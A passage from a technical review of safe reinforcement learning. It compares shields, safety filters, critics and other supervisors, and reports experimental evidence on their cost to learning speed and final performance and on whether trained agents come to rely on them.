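Without a simulator or old records, the data must come from the agent's own training. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that starts with a list of possible transitions and counts how often each one occurs. By default, it re-estimates the transition probabilities and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

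A cautious shield can keep an agent from collecting the data that would correct the shield's risk estimates. If the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a shield that uses the upper estimate blocks the action. The agent then collects no more data on it, so the range never narrows, even if the true risk is 10%. The shield treats an untried action the same way as one known to be dangerous.

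The method therefore lets the agent bypass the shield on 5% of steps and pick a random action from the full list. When the researchers limited these random actions to the shield's allowed set, agents in two of the five test tasks missed better routes. An optimistic shield, which assumes the lowest risk in each range, can also keep the agent exploring. In an aircraft-avoidance task, assuming the highest risk did not always produce the safest final policy, because the shield kept the agent on the first tolerable route it found.

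Each experiment ran 100 times. In most tasks, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield that knew the true probabilities. The largest effect came in a task where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well. The final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes without a shield, about 4% with the adaptive shield and 4.5% with the shield that knew the true probabilities. The adaptive shield gave up much more reward for similar safety, averaging 8.3, compared with 19.9 for the fully informed shield and 30.4 without a shield. In the aircraft task, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe, although the shield's limit was 5%. The shield usually found no action within the limit in that task, so it had to allow the actions closest to the safest one.

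The method offers no guarantee during training. One of its estimators gives ranges with a stated confidence, but it needs more data than the others and sometimes stayed too imprecise to be useful.

### Proofs with blanks to fill in

Sometimes engineers know the form of a machine's equations but not the numbers in them. For example, a train's brakes may respond in proportion to the driver's command, but how strongly depends on the load and the weather. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets an expert prove in advance that a control rule is safe whenever those numbers fall within certain bounds. The proof leaves the bounds unspecified, and the system sets them from measurements during operation.

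Suppose a train travels at 20 metres per second and its measured braking strength is 0.9 m/s². Each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². For a lower bound on the true braking strength to have a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, it must lie 4.75 standard deviations below the measured value. With a single measurement, the bound is 0.425 m/s², so the train must start braking about 470 metres before the end of its permitted track. If 0.9 m/s² is instead the average of 100 independent measurements, the standard deviation is ten times smaller, the bound rises to about 0.85 m/s², and the distance falls to about 235 metres.

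Each new bound uses part of a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the engineer accepts. A learned policy can decide when to use the budget and which measurements to average, but it must choose the measurements without seeing their values, because otherwise it could average only the favourable ones. For a similar reason, a measurement used at one control step cannot be reused at a later one. If the assumptions about the equations and the noise hold, the probability of any violation stays within the budget.

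Feng and colleagues compared this shield with no shield and with a fixed shield that never tightened its bounds. Neither shield allowed a crash in any task. The table gives the average number of crashes without a shield and the return after training.

| Task | Training crashes, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
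| Train on varied tracks, steeper changes or less noise | 103 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on varied tracks, gentler changes or more noise | 94 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot crossing a river | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

In the river task, a robot has to find a bridge at night and can see it only from nearby with its lamp on. The fixed shield is never updated with the bridge's location, so it can never let the robot cross. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and move along the bank until it found the bridge. It could learn this safely because the bridge was visible from a safe distance.

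### Learning the whole model

If nobody can write down even the possible transitions, a supervisor can infer a model from what happens after each sequence of actions. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) does this by learning an automaton, the same kind of finite machine that describes a safety rule. The algorithm starts with a tree in which every recorded history leads to its own state, merges states whose recorded futures match, and then solves the safety game on the resulting automaton.

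Merging lets the shield block an action before the agent has tried it in that situation. If driving forward twice from one corridor ends in a wall, and a second corridor has produced the same observations so far, the algorithm may merge the two and prevent a collision in the second. Merging too readily would block harmless actions, so Waga and colleagues merge states only when their records match over a long enough stretch. Their shield allows actions that nobody has tried, which keeps the agent exploring but lets new accidents happen.

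Waga and colleagues trained agents on seven benchmarks, 30 times each. On a car-racing task, the shield cut the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour by about 77%. On a grid with two robots, the number of such episodes fell only from 6,996 to 5,623, and the final policy was safe in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% without the shield. The researchers think faulty merging probably blocked useful exploration in the grid task.

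The method provides no guarantee until the automaton includes everything the real system can do. After that, the guarantee is as certain as an ordinary shield's, but the agent has no sure way to tell when it has reached that point. The method also assumes that the system behaves deterministically once the agent and the environment have each moved.

Automata need a manageable set of distinct observations, which camera images do not provide. He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, instead use a latent world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how the list will change after each action. A second network estimates whether a predicted state breaks the safety rule. Before the agent acts, the shield simulates several possible futures and blocks the action if the share containing a violation exceeds a threshold.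 With 20 futures and a 10% threshold, the shield blocks the action if three or more contain a predicted violation.

The simulated futures follow the agent's own policy to save computation. Miller and colleagues' warning about switches that rely on the untrusted controller's predicted path therefore applies here too.

He et al. start training with the shield switched off and turn it on only when the violation predictor has stopped improving much. An untrained predictor might label every state unsafe, and the agent would then never collect the data needed to correct it. The delay leaves the agent unprotected early in training, when it has learned least. The experiments showed less unsafe behaviour during training, but the method has no formal guarantee.

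### Judging actions without a model

A **safety critic** estimates how much harm will follow an action without predicting future states. It is trained as in Q-learning, but with recorded costs instead of rewards. If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the critic's value for an action is roughly the probability that a collision will follow.

*ProSh* uses such a critic to estimate the lowest expected cost still achievable after each action. If the policy's choice would exceed the risk budget, the shield sometimes substitutes the action with the lowest estimated cost. Suppose the budget is 0.2, the proposed action has an estimated cost of 0.3, and the safest action has an estimated cost of 0.1. Ignoring discounting, the shield executes each with probability one half, for an expected cost of 0.2. If the true cost of the proposed action is 0.5, the actual expected cost is 0.3, which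 exceeds the budget.

ProSh's guarantee accounts for this by bounding the expected cost in terms of the critic's largest error, but without a model, nobody knows how large that error is. The critic also tends to underestimate the risk of whichever action looks safest. Suppose two actions each have a true risk of 0.10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.05 too high or too low. The lower of the two estimates then averages 0.075. ProSh borrows techniques that reduce the corresponding bias in reward learning. In its tests, agents had fewer cost violations than with competing methods, even early in training.

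A **recovery policy** is a backup controller that learns to get the agent out of danger. A critic usually decides when the recovery policy takes over. Recovery RL trains both on examples of violations before the main task begins. Someone has to collect those examples, perhaps in a simulator or at low speed. The recovery policy may fail in situations the examples did not cover, and a critic trained on the same examples may not detect the failure.

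**Neural reachability** trains a network to approximate V, the safety margin from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. In a system without disturbances, V satisfies

V(s) = min(m(s), max over a of V(s′)),

where m(s) is the current margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and s′ is the state that follows action a. The network learns by adjusting its values until the two sides agree on recorded data.

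A critic that receives only collision labels learns nothing directly from a near miss. A reachability network learns more, because a robot that passes a wall at 20 centimetres records a smaller margin than one that passes at 20 metres. But an engineer has to define the margin, and the robot has to measure it.

### Remembering accidents and copying people

A supervisor can also work from a record of past catastrophes. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes one that stores every catastrophic combination of state and action in a table and forbids it from then on. The agent never repeats a recorded mistake, but it has to make each mistake once. A group of agents can reduce its total accidents by sharing a table. If 1,000 situations each contain one fatal action, ten cars with separate tables could have up to 10,000 accidents between them.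 With a shared table they could have up to 1,000, provided that each entry reaches the other cars before they face the same situation.

Shperberg and colleagues tested the table in a small grid where some tiles might contain lava. Only the agent with the table reliably learned the best route. A risk-averse method made fewer mistakes because it hardly moved. Ten agents that shared a table learned the best behaviour about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables.

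The test assumed that the agent finds out at once which action was catastrophic, but the harmful action may come long before the harm. In the earlier cliff example, forbidding the last action before the fall would not prevent the fall. Shperberg and colleagues suggest replaying the accident backwards in a simulator or asking experts to investigate, as they do after air accidents. The table also fails for continuous quantities such as position and speed, because an agent almost never returns to exactly the same values. A neural network could generalise to similar states, but it might allow a recorded mistake or block a safe action.

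People can recognise many dangers without experiencing them first. In 2017, William Saunders and colleagues had a person watch an agent learn to play Atari games and block catastrophic actions before they took effect. After about four hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking. The scheme prevented every catastrophe that was easy to recognise, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. It reduced the number of more complex catastrophes but did not eliminate them, and the agent found situations that the classifier misjudged. Saunders and colleagues concluded that harder environments would require an impractical amount of human labour. The approach works only if the person sees the danger in time, so it suits tasks that are slow or can be paused better than fast driving.

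Another way to use human knowledge is to write it down directly. In *Safety Through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024), the user lists actions that are unsafe or can never be part of the best solution, and the shield blocks them. The shield needs no model of the actions' consequences. The list doesn't have to be complete, but the agent has to learn about any unlisted dangers from failure.

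### Why learning about danger is circular

A supervisor exists to prevent accidents, yet a supervisor that learns from experience needs accidents to learn from. Vignola and colleagues' argument, that no policy can be certified safe without prior knowledge, applies equally to supervisors. Each method gets its knowledge of danger from somewhere:

| Supervisor | What it needs at the start | Harm while it learns | Guarantee |
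|---|---|---|---|
| Shield with probability ranges | Possible transitions or their minimum probability; a simulator or old records | None new | Statistical |
| Shield updated in training | Possible transitions | Violations during training | None during training |
| Proof with blanks | Form of the equations; limits on noise | Limited by the safety budget | Statistical |
| Learned automaton | Labels for violations | Violations until the automaton is accurate | Certain only after that |
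| Latent world model | Labels for violations | Violations, mostly early | None |
| Critic or recovery policy | A cost signal | Violations, unless old records supply them | None, or one that depends on an unknown error |
| Neural reachability | A measurable safety margin | Close approaches and violations | None without a separate check |
| Table of catastrophes | A way to identify the harmful action | Each catastrophe once | Certain against exact repeats |
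| Classifier trained on human blocks | A person who recognises the danger in time | Whatever the person misses | None |

A successful supervisor also prevents the agent from generating the data the supervisor needs to learn from. If it wrongly blocks a safe action, the agent never tries that action, and the mistake can last forever. When it wrongly allows a dangerous action, an accident exposes the mistake. Letting the agent explore outside the supervisor's limits corrects wrongly blocked actions but causes more accidents. Accidents in a simulator hurt nobody, but a simulator reveals only the dangers its makers built into it, so it too depends on prior knowledge.

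Rare failures make the problem worse. If an action causes an accident once in 10,000 uses, the probability of seeing no accident in n uses is (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. After n uses without an accident, the upper end of the 95% range for the accident probability is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or roughly 3.7/n, under the formula that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use.

| Uses without an accident | Probability of such a record | Highest accident rate in the 95% range |
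|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.037% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.0037% |

A critic or table that learned from 1,000 uses would therefore most likely have no example of the accident. To show that the accident rate is below one in 10,000, engineers would need about 37,000 uses without an accident. Even the largest sample in Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' experiments, 20,000 per action and state, could at best have shown a rate below about one in 5,400.

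That figure is for a single probability. If a model has 500 combinations of state and action with two possible outcomes each, the engineer must estimate 1,000 probabilities. For 95% confidence in all of them together, each range can have an error probability of at most 0.005% under the formula. The engineer must then try each combination about 106,000 times without an accident, or 53 million times in total. At one trial per second, this would take about 20 months. A fast simulator could finish much sooner, but on a real machine the engineer would also have to put the machine into every dangerous state 106,000 times for each action.

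## Does supervision slow learning or lower final performance?

A supervisor changes what the agent can try, so there are good reasons to expect it to hurt learning or performance. An agent kept out of certain situations may never find a route that runs through them. Overrides can also distort the learning signal, as when projection turns proposals of 6 and 60 into the same action with the same reward. A policy that takes no account of the supervisor can trigger the same correction repeatedly, which control engineers call chattering. For example, a drone might fly up to a forbidden zone, back off when the filter corrects it, and then head for the zone again.

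Learning speed and final performance need separate measurements because a supervisor can improve one and harm the other. Learning speed is how much experience or computing time the agent needs to reach a given return. Final performance is the return the agent gets once more training no longer improves it.

### Why a perfect filter costs nothing in the long run

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that a safety filter need not lower final performance at all. Their theorem is about a perfect filter, written φ, which takes the state s and the proposed action a and returns the action that the machine carries out. An action counts as safe if every state it could lead to lies in the largest safe set. A perfect filter then meets two conditions:

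- φ(s, a) is safe, whatever the agent proposes.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

The agent learns in a filtered Markov decision process, in which proposing a in state s earns the reward r(s, φ(s, a)) and leads to the next state with probability P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)). As before, the filter counts as part of the environment. The theorem makes three claims about this process:

- **Safety.** The system stays in the safe set throughout training, however bad the policy is.
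- **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
- **Optimality.** If a policy's return in the filtered process is within ε of the best possible, then the same policy, run through the same filter, is within ε of the best return any safe policy can earn.

Safety follows from the definition of the filter, provided that every episode starts in the safe set. Learning converges because the supervisor and the environment together form an ordinary Markov decision process, which is the same reason Alshiekh and colleagues gave for shields.

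Optimality depends on which actions can come out of the filter. Unsafe actions never do, and every safe action does if the agent proposes it. The best proposal is therefore worth exactly as much as the best safe action:

max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′)] = max over safe a of [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)],

where E V(s′) is the expected value of the next state. The left side determines the value of the best policy in the filtered process, and the right side determines the value of the best safe policy in the original one. Because γ is below 1, only one value function can satisfy each equation, so the two best policies have the same value in every state.

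For example, suppose a state offers two safe actions, worth 1 and 2, and an unsafe action worth 5. If the agent proposes the unsafe action, the filter replaces it with the safe action worth 1, so the agent earns 1. The agent can still earn 2, the most any safe agent could earn, by proposing the other safe action.

The convergence claim still requires the algorithm's usual conditions, such as enough exploration, to hold inside the filtered process. The theorem does not cover how long learning takes, which Oh and colleagues leave to future work.

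### What a strict filter takes away

Most real filters also block some safe actions, so the agent chooses from a smaller set and its best possible return can only stay the same or fall. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, and each step it takes multiplies the value of that reward by 0.9. A safe route of 5 steps is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the filter wrongly blocks that route and the best remaining one takes 9 steps, the value falls to 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. More training can't recover the lost third, because the filter blocks the shorter route whatever the robot proposes.

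The loss depends on the task. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the same detour lowers the value only from 0.95 to 0.91. If the filter blocks every route, the value is zero. Something close to this happened in Feng and colleagues' river task, where the fixed shield never let the robot cross the bridge. On their varied train tracks, agents earned over a third less under the stricter fixed shield than under the adaptive one, and they were no safer.

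A filter learned from data can also become too strict. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a learned filter tested on a cart that must reach a goal while balancing a pole. When the researchers removed one regularisation term from the filter's training objective, the filter still worked well but control performance fell, which a test that counted only failures would have missed. They concluded that the filter had become valid but restrictive.

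### Final performance in experiments

Oh and colleagues tested their approach with a small simulated car on two Safety Gymnasium tasks. In the Goal task, the car has to reach a fixed target without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it has to drive fast along a circle without crossing the wall. The car has 72 sensor readings in one task and 40 in the other, far too many for a grid calculation of the largest safe set. The team therefore trained a neural network to estimate the safety margin, along with a backup policy to preserve it, and built two filters from them:

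- The value filter relies on the network's estimate of whether an action is safe.
- The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the backup policy. It accepts the action only if the car reaches a safe stop.

The filtered agents learned with soft actor-critic (SAC). Oh and colleagues compared them with an unfiltered SAC agent, whose episodes ended at any violation, and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations. They trained each method five times, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

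The rollout filter allowed no violations in any run. The value filter allowed some because of errors in its network, but fewer than either unfiltered method. On Goal, both filtered agents finished with about the same return as unfiltered SAC. On Circle, the agent with the rollout filter had a clearly higher return than the others. CPO's return was much lower within the step limit. After training to convergence, CPO caught up on Goal but stayed below the rollout-filter agent on Circle.

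These results suggest that an imperfect filter can be permissive enough for tasks like these. They don't test the theorem, since nobody knows how close either filter came to perfect. The higher return on Circle means that the other methods had not found the best safe behaviour, because filtering cannot raise the limit on what a safe agent can earn. Unfiltered SAC was also strongly penalised for violations, since each one ended the episode and all further reward. The experiment therefore does not measure what an agent could earn if it could hit the wall without ending the episode.

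*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) comes closer to measuring that, using a simulated drone that had to follow a figure-eight in five seconds. Perfect tracking would score 250, but it would also take the drone outside the permitted area, which was 5% smaller than the figure. The team trained each version five times with PPO and tested it from 100 starting points.

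| Training | Flight | Best average score |
|---|---|---|
| Without a filter | Without a filter | 229.0 |
| Without a filter | With the filter | 210.3 |
| With the filter | With the filter | 214.1 |

The best score fell by about 15 points, from 229.0 to 214.1, when the drone had to obey the rule in both training and flight. Some of that drop comes from the rule itself and would affect any safe drone, and some may come from the filter's strictness. Training with the filter did no harm compared with training without it, but the gain of 3.8 points is small next to a standard deviation of about 14 in each score.

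The filtered drones also received a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction. A penalty weight of 1 gave the best score, 214.1, but a weight of 100 lowered it to 202.4, below the best drone trained without a filter. An engineer who saw only the result for a weight of 100 might blame the filter for a loss caused by the penalty.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then trained policies in a more detailed simulator and flew each one five times on a real drone with the filter on. The best policy trained with the filter scored 316.1 out of 375. Policies trained without it scored 263.5 with no penalty for violating the limits and 311.7 with a penalty. The penalty alone therefore gave most of the improvement, but that policy violated the limits on 14.3% of its training steps, compared with 6.3% for the best policy trained with the filter.

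Alshiekh and colleagues' 2017 experiments gave mixed but mostly favourable results. In a 9-by-9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. A shielded agent reached the maximum reward, as did an agent with neither a shield nor large penalties. An agent with large penalties and no shield did not, so the penalties hurt performance more than the shield did in this grid. In a larger grid, most shielded agents settled on poorer paths.

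Alshiekh and colleagues' shield had no effect on the score in *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine collects divers. The shield forced the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing without divers while it still had enough oxygen. In the hot-water tank experiment, shielded and unshielded agents all reached an optimal policy. They do not state how many times they repeated each experiment, so small differences between their learning curves are weak evidence.

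Supervision may raise final performance when the filter contributes useful knowledge of its own. Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, trained a simulated car to drift round a bend that tightened from a radius of 40 metres to 20. The learned policy chose how sharply the car should turn and estimated the road's friction. The filter adjusted the turn to keep the car within 1.5 metres of the path, and a third component controlled the steering and rear wheels. With the filter, the average heading error was 41.7% lower and the average distance from the path was 26.0% lower than without it.

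Besides blocking unsafe turns, this filter planned ten steps ahead using equations for the car's position on the path, and it smoothed out sudden changes in the turn. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having a second planner. Other measures hardly changed. For example, the error in speed rose from 0.46 to 0.48 metres per second. Zhou and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so chance may account for some of the difference.

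### Learning speed

A supervisor can speed up learning by sparing the agent a long series of failures. How much this helps depends on how often the task leads the agent into danger. In Oh and colleagues' Circle task, the agent earns more by driving faster, which makes it more likely to hit the wall. The agent with the rollout filter learned this task substantially faster than the others. In the Goal task, the agent can often drive straight to the target without meeting an obstacle, and the filter saved much less time. Neither comparison includes the 2 million steps that the team used to train the backup policy beforehand.

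The 2017 shielding experiments show a similar pattern. A simulated car learned to drive round a block faster with a shield and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, shielded agents reached the optimal policy much sooner with both Q-learning and Sarsa. In the grids, part of the speed-up came from extra updates. When the shield rejected an agent's only proposal, the agent updated its estimates for at least two actions, and an agent that ranked three proposals updated up to four. The shield also started with an exact model of the grid, which the unshielded agent had to discover by trial and error.

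More recently, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* tested agents in a grid where they could slip into lava. Shielded agents reached a high reward early in training with few violations. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

Training with a filter can take fewer steps but more computing time, because the filter runs a computation at every step. In the first drone simulation, each step took about five times as long with the filter, correction penalties and safe starting states as it did for the plain agent. The filtered agents reached 80% of their final score in about a tenth as many steps as the plain agent, and so in roughly half the computing time. To pass a score of 200, however, they needed 40% as many steps and about twice the computing time. Some of the saving in steps came from starting every episode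 in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan, rather than from the filter's overrides.

The filter's computing time matters less when the environment is slower. In the more detailed drone simulator, the filter increased the time per step by 14%, from 14.4 to 16.4 milliseconds. For the drifting car, it increased the total training time by 15%, from 16 hours 43 minutes to 19 hours 15 minutes. A real robot can't run faster than real time, so saving training steps is more valuable there, as long as the filter finishes its calculation between commands.

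**Changing the filter during training** can set learning back. In tests of the adaptive shield from *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reward dropped at the first update and recovered as the policy adapted. Updates caused temporary losses of this kind in three of the test tasks. Oh and colleagues' theorem requires a fixed filter, so it does not cover such a shield.

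**Distorted learning signals** can prevent an agent from finding the best policy even when the filter allows that policy. Markgraf and colleagues trained agents seven times on each of four tasks. When they built projection into a deterministic policy, several runs failed to converge, mainly on the more complex tasks. Extra loss terms fixed this, but these agents took 3 to 12 times as long to train as agents whose filter was part of the environment.

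The remedies work less well when the best route runs close to danger. In Markgraf and colleagues' navigation task, where an obstacle always stood between the start and the goal, every remedy they tried made agents with stochastic policies perform slightly worse. The same remedies gave large improvements in the pendulum and drone tasks, where the goal lies well inside the safe set. An engineer who adds a correction penalty to speed up learning should therefore check the final return excluding the penalty, especially if the task rewards passing close to obstacles.

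### Adding a filter only after training

Oh and colleagues' theorem covers a policy that learned with the filter on. If an engineer adds a filter to a finished policy, the policy may keep proposing actions that used to work but that the filter now blocks. In the first drone simulation, a policy trained without a filter or penalty scored 222.1 when it flew unfiltered and 200.2 once the filter was on. Its commands also changed abruptly, a sign of chattering. The team's measure of how fast the commands changed was 16.4 for this policy, compared with 7.5 for the best drone that had trained with the filter.

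*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, a simulated contest between four-legged robots on a field 5.2 metres long and 3 metres wide. Each robot tries to reach the opposite end first, and it loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a second version, one robot attacks and the other defends. The filter was learned by training against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail.

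The single-agent theorem does not apply directly to games, because each robot's safety and reward also depend on its opponent. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for two players with perfect filters. An equilibrium of the filtered game, meaning a pair of policies that neither player can improve on alone, is also an equilibrium of the original game as long as both players keep to safe policies. As in the single-agent case, a perfect filter leaves safe actions unchanged, so if a player could do better by switching to another safe policy in the original game, the same switch would work in the filtered one. The proof does not cover opponents who ignore the safety rules.

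Wu and colleagues trained each method five times and had all the resulting robots play each other. The table shows the percentage of games won.

| How the robot trained | Equal roles, no filter | Equal roles, filter on | Attack and defence, no filter | Attack and defence, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0 | 51.3 | 68.1 | 46.0 |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 41.6 |
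| CPO | 37.6 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| Penalty that adjusts itself | 37.2 | 44.6 | 63.0 | 49.5 |
| With the filter | – | 76.5 | – | 77.5 |

Adding the filter after training usually made the robots safer but did little to help them win. All four methods had fewer violations in the equal-roles game, and three did in the attack-and-defence game. For the fourth method, which ends an episode at a violation, the share of games without a violation stayed at about 69%. In the attack-and-defence game, three of the four methods won fewer games with the filter on. Wu and colleagues explain that the filter often interrupted these robots because they kept proposing unsafe actions in some states.

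In the equal-roles game, robots trained with the filter won 76.5% of their games, while robots trained with the self-adjusting penalty won only 44.6% once the filter was on. Most of that difference must come from how the robots played rather than from safety. A violation loses the game, but the penalty-trained robots avoided violations slightly more often with the filter on, in 91.5% of games compared with 90.0% for the robots that had trained with it.

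The robots that trained with the filter also learned feints and sudden stops earlier than the others. Wu and colleagues think this is because the filter braked or steadied the robot near danger, so the policy could focus its exploration on tactics. In trials against a person, the filter-trained robot scored in seven of ten attacks and held the person off in seven of ten defences. The next best robot succeeded in five attacks and six defences, but ten trials per role are too few to confirm the difference.

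## Do agents come to rely on their supervisor?

A policy relies on its supervisor if it is safe or successful only while the supervisor is active. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) test for this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* by running the same trained policy with the supervisor on and then off. A large drop in safety or success indicates reliance. Wu and colleagues' filter-trained robots always played with the filter on, so we can't tell from their win rate how they would behave without it.

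### A study of 880 agents

Hamilton and colleagues trained agents in 88 combinations of task, algorithm (PPO or SAC), supervisor and training method. They repeated each combination with ten random seeds and tested every final policy 100 times.

One task was to keep a pendulum upright. In the others, set in two or three dimensions, a spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from a second craft and had to come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The supervisor enforced a speed limit that was about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres and fell as the craft approached.

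The docking experiments used four supervisors: a Simplex switch and a barrier filter, each with either a written-down safe set or a simulated backup. The pendulum had only a Simplex switch with a simulated backup. There were five training methods:

- no supervisor and no safety penalty
- no supervisor, with a penalty for each violation
- a supervisor and no penalty
- a supervisor, with a penalty for each override
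- a supervisor, with the agent learning from the executed action

These are the percentages of successful dockings in two dimensions for PPO agents that trained with a supervisor:

| Supervisor | No penalty, on | No penalty, off | Penalty, on | Penalty, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex, written-down safe set | 85 | 83 | 88 | 89 |
| Simplex, simulated backup | 92 | 34 | 73 | 46 |
| Barrier filter, written-down safe set | 96 | 23 | 93 | 80 |
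| Barrier filter, simulated backup | 96 | 19 | 95 | 77 |

In the second row, switching the supervisor off cut success from 92% to 34% for agents trained without a penalty. Their average flight also shortened from 483 steps to 176, and the craft broke a speed limit on about 148 of those steps. These agents had been flying too fast and relying on the supervisor to slow them down.

An agent can rely on its supervisor even if its success rate barely drops when the supervisor is off. In the first row, agents trained without a penalty docked almost as often with the supervisor off as with it on, but they broke a speed limit on about 155 of 230 steps. Agents trained with a penalty did so on about one step in 700.

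Agents on the pendulum showed no such drop, except for PPO agents that learned from executed actions. Those agents needed about 28 overrides per 200-step episode and lasted only 65 steps on average with the supervisor off. The other PPO agents trained with the supervisor, with or without a penalty, kept the pendulum up in every test and triggered no overrides even when the supervisor was on.

A drop in success when the supervisor is switched off does not prove that training with it caused the reliance. Hamilton and colleagues tested PPO agents that had trained with neither a supervisor nor a penalty. These agents docked in 73% of tests with the Simplex supervisor and a simulated backup, and in 27% without the supervisor. They relied on it about as much as the agents that had trained with it. Agents trained with penalties but no supervisor docked in 91% of tests with it on and 93% with it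 off.

Across all the experiments, penalties without a supervisor were the most reliable way to train a policy that worked by itself. Training with a supervisor and an override penalty came second, and Hamilton and colleagues recommend it when the training itself has to be safe. But the two penalties were very different in size. In docking, an unsupervised agent lost at least 0.1 for each step over the speed limit, while a supervised agent lost 0.001 for each override. The difference in results may therefore be due as much to the size of the penalty as to the supervisor.

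Hamilton and colleagues also found reliance more often with PPO than with SAC. But SAC agents rarely learned to dock, partly because the task's designers chose its rewards with PPO in mind, so the docking results are weak evidence of which algorithm is more prone to reliance. Reliance also varied with the random seed, and even among agents trained with neither supervisor nor penalty, average success ranged from 20% to 47% across four sets of two-dimensional runs.

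The study began partly because Hamilton and colleagues had tried to replicate earlier work on safe reinforcement learning from its original code. They found three kinds of unfair comparison:

- Only the safe agents started from easier positions.
- The ordinary agents had to continue after a crash, and so had to learn how to recover from situations that no real vehicle could recover from.
- Researchers tuned the settings of their own method but left the ordinary algorithm at its defaults.

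Once Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. They add that many papers report a single training run, which lets researchers pick a favourable one.

### Taking a shield away

Könighofer and colleagues tested reliance in a two-player version of the game *Snake*, where a player can win by eating apples or by cutting off the other snake. The rewards encouraged the agent to cut off its opponent, which meant playing close to danger. One agent trained without a shield and three trained with one. Two of the shielded agents also received a penalty of 100 for every action the shield blocked, even if the agent had not proposed it. Each final policy played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without.

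| Training | Wins, shield off | Wins, shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalties for blocked actions | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield, penalties for blocked actions | 741 | 925 |

The shielded agents earned more reward during training, but with the shield off they lost more games and had more collisions than the agent trained without one. Penalizing blocked actions only partly fixed this. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the reason is that the penalty applies to a turn that might lead to a crash several moves later, whereas an unshielded agent is penalized for the crash itself. The shield also kept agents out of dangerous situations, so they may have had too little practice at escaping them. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training.

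In *Snake*, the agents had finished learning when the shield was removed. Carr and colleagues let their agents keep learning. They trained them on six small grid tasks in which the agent could observe only part of its surroundings. After 1,000 shielded episodes, they either switched the shield off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of violations over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the tasks.

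| Shield | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Withdrawn gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Kept on | 0 | 0 |

During a gradual withdrawal, the agent sometimes carries out an action that the shield would have blocked and learns from the result, while the shield still prevents most accidents. This worked well here, but it depends on a task reward that penalizes violations, and several of these tasks deducted 1,000 points for a violation. The gradual withdrawal also caused 27 violations that a permanent shield would have prevented. Carr and colleagues suggest gradual withdrawal for shields that are stricter than necessary, where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not dangerous.

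A supervisor can also improve training and rarely be needed afterwards. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained policies to choose both a command and how long to hold it before the next update, since fewer updates save communication. When they disabled the override and its penalty, the average time between updates fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart balancing a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a simulated drone. The comparison appears to be between separately trained policies, so it measures the supervisor's effect on training, not the effect of removing it from a trained policy. The policies trained with the supervisor needed it on fewer than 2% of steps on average.

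### Why unsafe proposals survive training

An agent can come to rely on its supervisor because it earns the same reward whether it proposes the best safe action or an unsafe action that the supervisor replaces with the best safe one, as in the earlier one-state example.

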